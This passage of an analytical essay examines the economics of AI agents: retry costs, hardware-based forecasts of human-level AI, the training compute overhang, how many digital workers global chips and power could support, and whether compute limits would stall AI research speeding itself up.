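| 80% | 28% | 48% | 73% |
| 95% | 13% | 33% | 58% |

Making the agent free would lower every figure in the table by only three percentage points, while raising its success rate from 50% to 80% would lower them by 30 points. At these prices, a company would do better to pay several times as much for a more reliable agent than to look for a cheaper one. Software is a favourable case because automatic tests can do much of the checking. Reviewing a legal argument or a medical plan may take nearly as long as writing one.

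Retrying at $7 an attempt helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because failures tend to repeat. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time, and the average cost would fall to about $85, including a check after each attempt.

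Suppose each attempt at a task with mixed results has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt still succeeds half the time overall, but 37.5% of the tasks remain undone after three attempts, compared with 12.5% if the attempts were independent.

| Attempts allowed before a person takes over | Average cost if attempts are independent | Average cost with METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $151 | $151 |
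| 2 | $107 | $147 |
| 3 | $85 | $150 |

With the pattern METR found, a second attempt saves $4 and a third cancels most of that saving. The company would save more if it knew beforehand which tasks the agent always fails. If it gave those straight to a person and allowed the agent up to three attempts at each of the others, the average cost would fall to about $119.

Undetected mistakes can cost more than all of this. Suppose the professional overlooks one failure in ten, and each one eventually costs ten times the price of the task, or $2,400. With one attempt per task, half of the attempts fail, so 5% of tasks contain a hidden mistake. These mistakes add an average of 50% of the human price per task, while not redoing the failed work saves 5%. The full cost ratio rises from 63% to 108%, making the agent more expensive than the person. People also make mistakes, so a fair comparison would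 count only the additional ones. If the professional working alone made equally costly mistakes in 2% of tasks, the human price would rise to 120% of its original level, and the agent would again be slightly cheaper.

Many companies will have people and agents work together rather than have an agent try first and a person correct its work afterwards. A time horizon is then a poor guide to how much money they save. METR (2026) notes that estimating the saving would require measuring how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that measured the result directly. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to make as much progress as the others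 made in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 would save money overall if using it cost less than $540 more than using Opus 4.6.

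## What cheap computation implies for the speed and scale of AI progress

Drexler concludes that when software with broad competence appears, affordable hardware will probably have substantially more capacity than a human brain. He does not say when the software will appear.

People tend to draw three claims from this conclusion: that human-level software will run fast, that it will run in many copies, and that it will arrive soon. The capacity ratio bears on the first two. For someone who owns *M* machines of 1 PFLOP/s:

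**Number of copies × speed relative to a person = R × *M***

If R is 10, a hundred machines could run 1,000 copies at human speed, or 100 copies at ten times human speed. The third claim needs other evidence, because R does not depend on how long the software takes to develop.

In practice, running more copies of an AI model is easier than making each copy faster. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second. An H100 that must read 40 gigabytes of parameters for each token can generate at most 84 tokens per second for one user, about ten times as fast. Splitting the model across several chips raises this limit, but laboratory tests and clients' replies would still take time.

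### Forecasting a date from hardware

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves at the same pace as the computers its researchers use. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second throughout, because funding fell and more groups shared it. The computing power available to AI programs then doubled every year, and programs that could read print and recognise speech soon followed. Chess programs, which had kept their access to the largest machines, had improved all along.

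In 1998, Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second. He expected machines that fast to be cheap in the 2020s and to reach home computers before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once the hardware serving as their brains cost about $1,000. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Its peak speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, hardware reached the speed and price Moravec forecast by the time he expected.

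Software did not advance on the same schedule. By Drexler's estimate, a laboratory could buy more computing capacity than a human brain has for $150,000 in 2017, when the best programs could name objects and translate single sentences. Nine years later, agents complete programming tasks that take a person many hours, but they still fall short of a good employee on much professional work. Moravec also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers would gradually flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. But computers learned to converse on almost any subject while robots were still clumsy with their hands. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had recorded a comparable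 amount of manual work.

Carlsmith warned in 2020 against expecting human-level AI soon just because the hardware was sufficient, since he considered creating or training the software a substantial further challenge. That year Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the size of that challenge in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train, rather than run, transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

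One of her lower estimates was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years (10^9 seconds). Her highest was the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which depended on how much data a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity would need. She combined these with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and better algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

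Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost no evidence about the other. He added that the computation required also depends on what researchers know, and that one new idea could reduce it by an unpredictable amount. He pointed out that Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to forecast human-level machines for around 2010.

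Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the required computation would halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that progress does not come as a smooth series of halvings. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that biological comparisons were more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

Evidence since 2017 supports parts of both positions. That year a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which nobody could have derived from a synapse count. But the transformer became powerful through an enormous increase in training computation. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500,000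 times the roughly 10^21 FLOP needed to train the translation system in Drexler's example. Between the two, the price of a PFLOP/s fell only about sixfold. The price of a machine that could run human-level software was therefore a poor guide to when the software would exist.

Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as Cotra estimated for a human upbringing, but only a tiny fraction of her estimate for evolution. Models trained with about that much computation already do skilled work, so the lower part of her range has been more informative than the top. AI has not yet had effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and her forecast date for them could still prove right.

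### Training on one machine and on 700,000

Drexler argued that training could also be fast by human standards. The image and speech systems he considered needed about 10^19 FLOP, or a little under three hours on a 1 PFLOP/s machine. The translation system needed about 10^21 FLOP, or about 12 days on the same machine. Children take months or years to learn the same things, although they need far less data.

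Such a machine would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 16,000 years to train Grok 4. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. At a third of its peak speed, it could train Grok 4 in 25 days. Moravec imagined factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the machines that would run the finished programs.

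Drexler also expected broadly competent software to need more efficient training than the systems in his examples, because it would have to learn from single cases, as people do. Developers instead achieved breadth by training with vastly more text and computation.

His other argument has held up better. Developers can spread the cost of training over every later use of a system, so an expensive training run need not make each use expensive:

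**Computation per use = computation to run it once + training computation / number of uses**

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware in autumn 2025 to perform about 10^25 FLOP a day running its models. At that rate, training a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as 50 days of use. If the model stays in service for a year, training adds about 14% to the computation used for each answer.

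The final training run accounts for only part of the computing used to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. In 2025 OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between research and running models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Including all the research therefore roughly doubles the computation attributed to each use. That would lower an R of 100 to 50, which hardly affects Drexler's conclusion.

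Spreading the computation used in training over a model's use works only for a developer with a huge number of users. A company with a hundredth of OpenAI's traffic would need almost 14 years of use to match the computation in one such training run, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Many companies could afford to run a leading model, but few can afford to make one. Open-weight models reduce this problem because Meta and Moonshot pay for the training, and anyone with enough computer memory can run the result.

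Training could also become a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and OpenAI's capacity for running models grows at the world's rate, the 14% will become about 45% in three years.

### The overhang that training leaves behind

The argument about hardware overhang depends on whether hardware limits training a system or running it. If training is the obstacle, the developer must own or rent far more hardware than one copy needs, and all of it becomes available to run more copies when training ends. Sandberg and Shulman expected few copies at first if hardware was the last obstacle, but this assumes that the obstacle is running the system.

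The size of this overhang follows from the usual rules of 6 FLOP per active parameter for each training token and 2 FLOP for each token when the model runs. If a computer trains a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds and then runs the model equally efficiently, it can process:

**3*D* / *T* tokens per second**

Suppose training a model takes 100 days and 30 trillion tokens. The same chips could then run the trained model at about 10 million tokens per second, whatever its size. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 37,000 to 370,000 people at once on the tasks the model can do.

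Those numbers are somewhat high, because chips use less of their peak speed when generating text than when training a model. Epoch AI assumes that they reach only 5 to 30% of it when running a model. But even a tenth as many copies would still mean thousands on the day training finished.

In 2026, customers are already competing for suitable chips, so to run a new system, its owner would have to take capacity away from other uses, including training the system's successor. By contrast, in the older picture of an overhang, suitable computers stand idle until someone writes the right program.

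### How many workers the world's chips could run

Estimates of the number of copies depend on how much computation counts as one person's work. Epoch AI made several estimates for OpenAI alone, based on about 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. At the speed of human thought, a person uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million digital workers. Based on METR's tasks, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

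If each worker needed Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the same hardware could support only about 100,000 digital brains working around the clock. That is equivalent to about 350,000 workers on eight-hour shifts, a twentieth of the median. We should expect a gap like this if language models do their tasks with much less computation than a whole brain uses.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. The table converts these running chips into equivalent numbers of workers. The brain-based rows assume that programs run at a third of the chips' peak speed. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models already solve. The rows based on tokens per second use Epoch AI's figures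 for a model like Kimi K2.6 running on NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up about 40% of the world's supply.

| Basis of the estimate | Workers running at once | Equivalent people working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s | 53,000 | 160,000 |
| 500 million tokens per second, 8 million per working day | 1.8 million | 5.4 million |
| Brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 5.3 million | 16 million |
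| Half an H100-hour per hour of work | 32 million | 96 million |
| OpenAI estimate scaled up to all chips | 78 million | 230 million |
| Brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s | 530 million | 1.6 billion |
| 20 billion tokens per second, 240,000 per working day | 2.4 billion | 7.2 billion |

The highest figure assumes short requests of about 8,000 tokens and equates a model's token with a unit of human thought. Agents on long jobs read much more. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the same chips generate 500 million tokens per second, a fortieth as many. The middle rows, from about 5 million to 230 million people, are the most relevant because three of the four start from work that AI agents have actually done or tokens they have used. An independent estimate, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), gives 6.8 million worldwide in early 2026. It assumes a faster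 worker, who writes about 100 tokens per second throughout a 160-hour month.

Capacity has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year and its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Applying the second figure to the middle rows gives roughly 25 million to a billion workers at the end of 2026, compared with a human workforce of about 3.5 billion. These numbers cover only tasks that AI can do, so they don't mean that AI could fill that many jobs. A person would still have to do any parts of a job that AI can't.

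In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) thinks people's interest and comfort will limit the number of digital minds before computation does. He counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and the ability to act in an environment, and thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, most of them companions, assistants and game characters. Interest and comfort may limit the number of companions, since each person wants only so many, but employers' demand for cheap labour is much harder to satisfy.

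### Chips and power

Demand for tokens already seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, rise about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold. This comparison is uncertain because the indicators don't account for the size of the models used. But the price of renting a graphics chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, which is consistent with a shortage.

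Human-level software would make the shortage worse. If half an hour on an H100 replaced an hour of work at $40, an employer would gain from renting the chip at any price below $80 an hour. The chip rents for $2.74 an hour, so its rent could rise almost thirtyfold before people became cheaper. Today's low price of computation therefore depends on chips not yet being able to do most jobs. If they could, much of the saving would go to chip owners until manufacturers made enough chips to meet demand.

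The leading developers could expand for a while by taking chips from others, but then they would have to wait for new ones. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the five had taken over every other AI chip in operation, including those used for selecting advertisements and recommending videos, their capacity would have grown only 2.6-fold.

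Building more factories and data centres would take time and a lot of money. Spending on AI chips and data centres is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, fourfold growth in their computing would require that spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined investment of five large technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

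Whether electricity becomes the limit depends on how much computation each AI worker needs. Epoch AI multiplies the power of chips by 2.5 to get the power of a whole facility, including cooling, so an H100 in a data centre takes about 1.75 kilowatts. If a worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s and chips run at a third of their peak speed, each worker takes three chips and more than 5 kilowatts. Running 3.5 billion workers at once would use about 18 terawatts, five times the world's average electricity generation.

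Agents on new hardware could need far less power. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports NVIDIA's result that one megawatt can run about 61,400 coding agents at once. That is 16 watts per agent, slightly less than a human brain uses. At this rate, 3.5 billion agents would need 57 gigawatts, less than twice the 31 gigawatts that New York State uses at its peak. The test counted active agents but didn't measure how much work each one did, so an agent that could fully replace a worker would probably need more than 16 watts. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300. At the lower one, chips would run short well before electricity did.

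### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Several million digital workers would add little to a world economy with billions of people, but they could make a large difference to AI research, where Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading companies at around 10,000. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a scenario that many people in San Francisco expect, in which a company creates a system that matches its best researchers and runs millions of copies. The copies would find ways to build a better system, which would then take over the research.

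This need not involve any new hardware, because better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers. A simple model shows when the process would accelerate. Let *r* be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the rate of research is proportional to the software's efficiency. Then:

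**Time for the next doubling of research = 2^(1 − *r*) × time for the last one**

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, and progress speeds up until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% more time, and progress slows down. Whether cheap labour makes progress accelerate therefore depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Evidence from 2026 shows AI contributing more to research, but it doesn't yet show a process of this kind. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. This spending is an input to research, and its growth can't continue for long, since twelve monthly doublings would be a 4,000-fold increase. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 also got more out of a fixed amount of experimental computing than the best human experts did. As for results, Epoch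 AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing power a dollar buys grows only 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, so most of the rest must come from better models and software. People did much of the research behind those gains, using a rapidly growing number of chips.

The limited supply of chips is the most serious obstacle to the feedback argument. Researchers learn what works in AI by training models and measuring the results, which takes computation however many researchers there are. Suppose the five leading developers use half of their 6.1 million H100-equivalents for research, the share OpenAI used in 2025. With 10,000 human researchers, each has about 300 chips for experiments. If the developers add a million AI researchers, each running on half a chip, the additions take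 up 500,000 chips and leave only about 2.5 for each researcher, human or AI, to use for experiments.

How much research would speed up depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. The labour has increased about a hundredfold, while the computing left for experiments has fallen by 16%. If progress depends equally on both, in proportion to the square root of their product, it becomes about nine times as fast. If every advance requires a fixed amount of experimental computing, adding the million researchers slows progress by 16%.

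The same distinction changes the condition for runaway progress. Suppose research output is proportional to labour^*a* × experiments^(1 − *a*), and the number of experiments is fixed. Runaway progress then requires *r* to exceed 1/*a* rather than 1. If *a* is one half, efficiency would have to double more than twice for every doubling of research.

Supporters of the feedback argument can reply that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If it reduces the computing needed for each experiment in the same proportion as for each AI researcher, the condition returns to *r* above 1. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much as the best experts from the same computing. If a million AI researchers all did as well, progress would almost double even in the case where every advance needs a fixed amount of computing. This efficiency has been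 doubling every three months.

The strongest response is that the important experiments keep getting larger. Some methods work in small models and fail in big ones, so developers have to test methods near the scale at which they will use them. The computing used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year, but the world's computing capacity has recently grown only 2.6-fold a year. If both trends continue, the number of full-scale runs the world's chips could perform will fall by about half each year. Running more small experiments would not make up for that if only large ones gave reliable results.

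Past data are not enough to tell which of these views is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how four AI companies had combined researchers and computing between 2014 and 2024. Labour appeared able to replace research computing when they measured computing in the ordinary way, but the two appeared to be needed together when they measured it by how many experiments near the scale of the leading models it could run. If the second result is right, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little.

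Research may also be hard to divide. Somebody has to split up the work, coordinate it and combine the results, and the economist Philip Trammell objects that standard models leave this out (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). These models let any number of virtual researchers work in parallel, with each doubling of their number giving the same proportional boost. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, a million workers can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. Trammell argues that such limits could delay runaway progress or prevent it.

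Faster workers would get around part of this limit, since an AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person also completes the sequential steps ten times as fast. But faster thinking does not shorten a training run in the same way. If an experiment takes an hour, a researcher who thinks of it in a minute instead of a day cuts the total time from about a day to about an hour. If the experiment takes three months on most of a company's chips, the total time falls by only about 1%.
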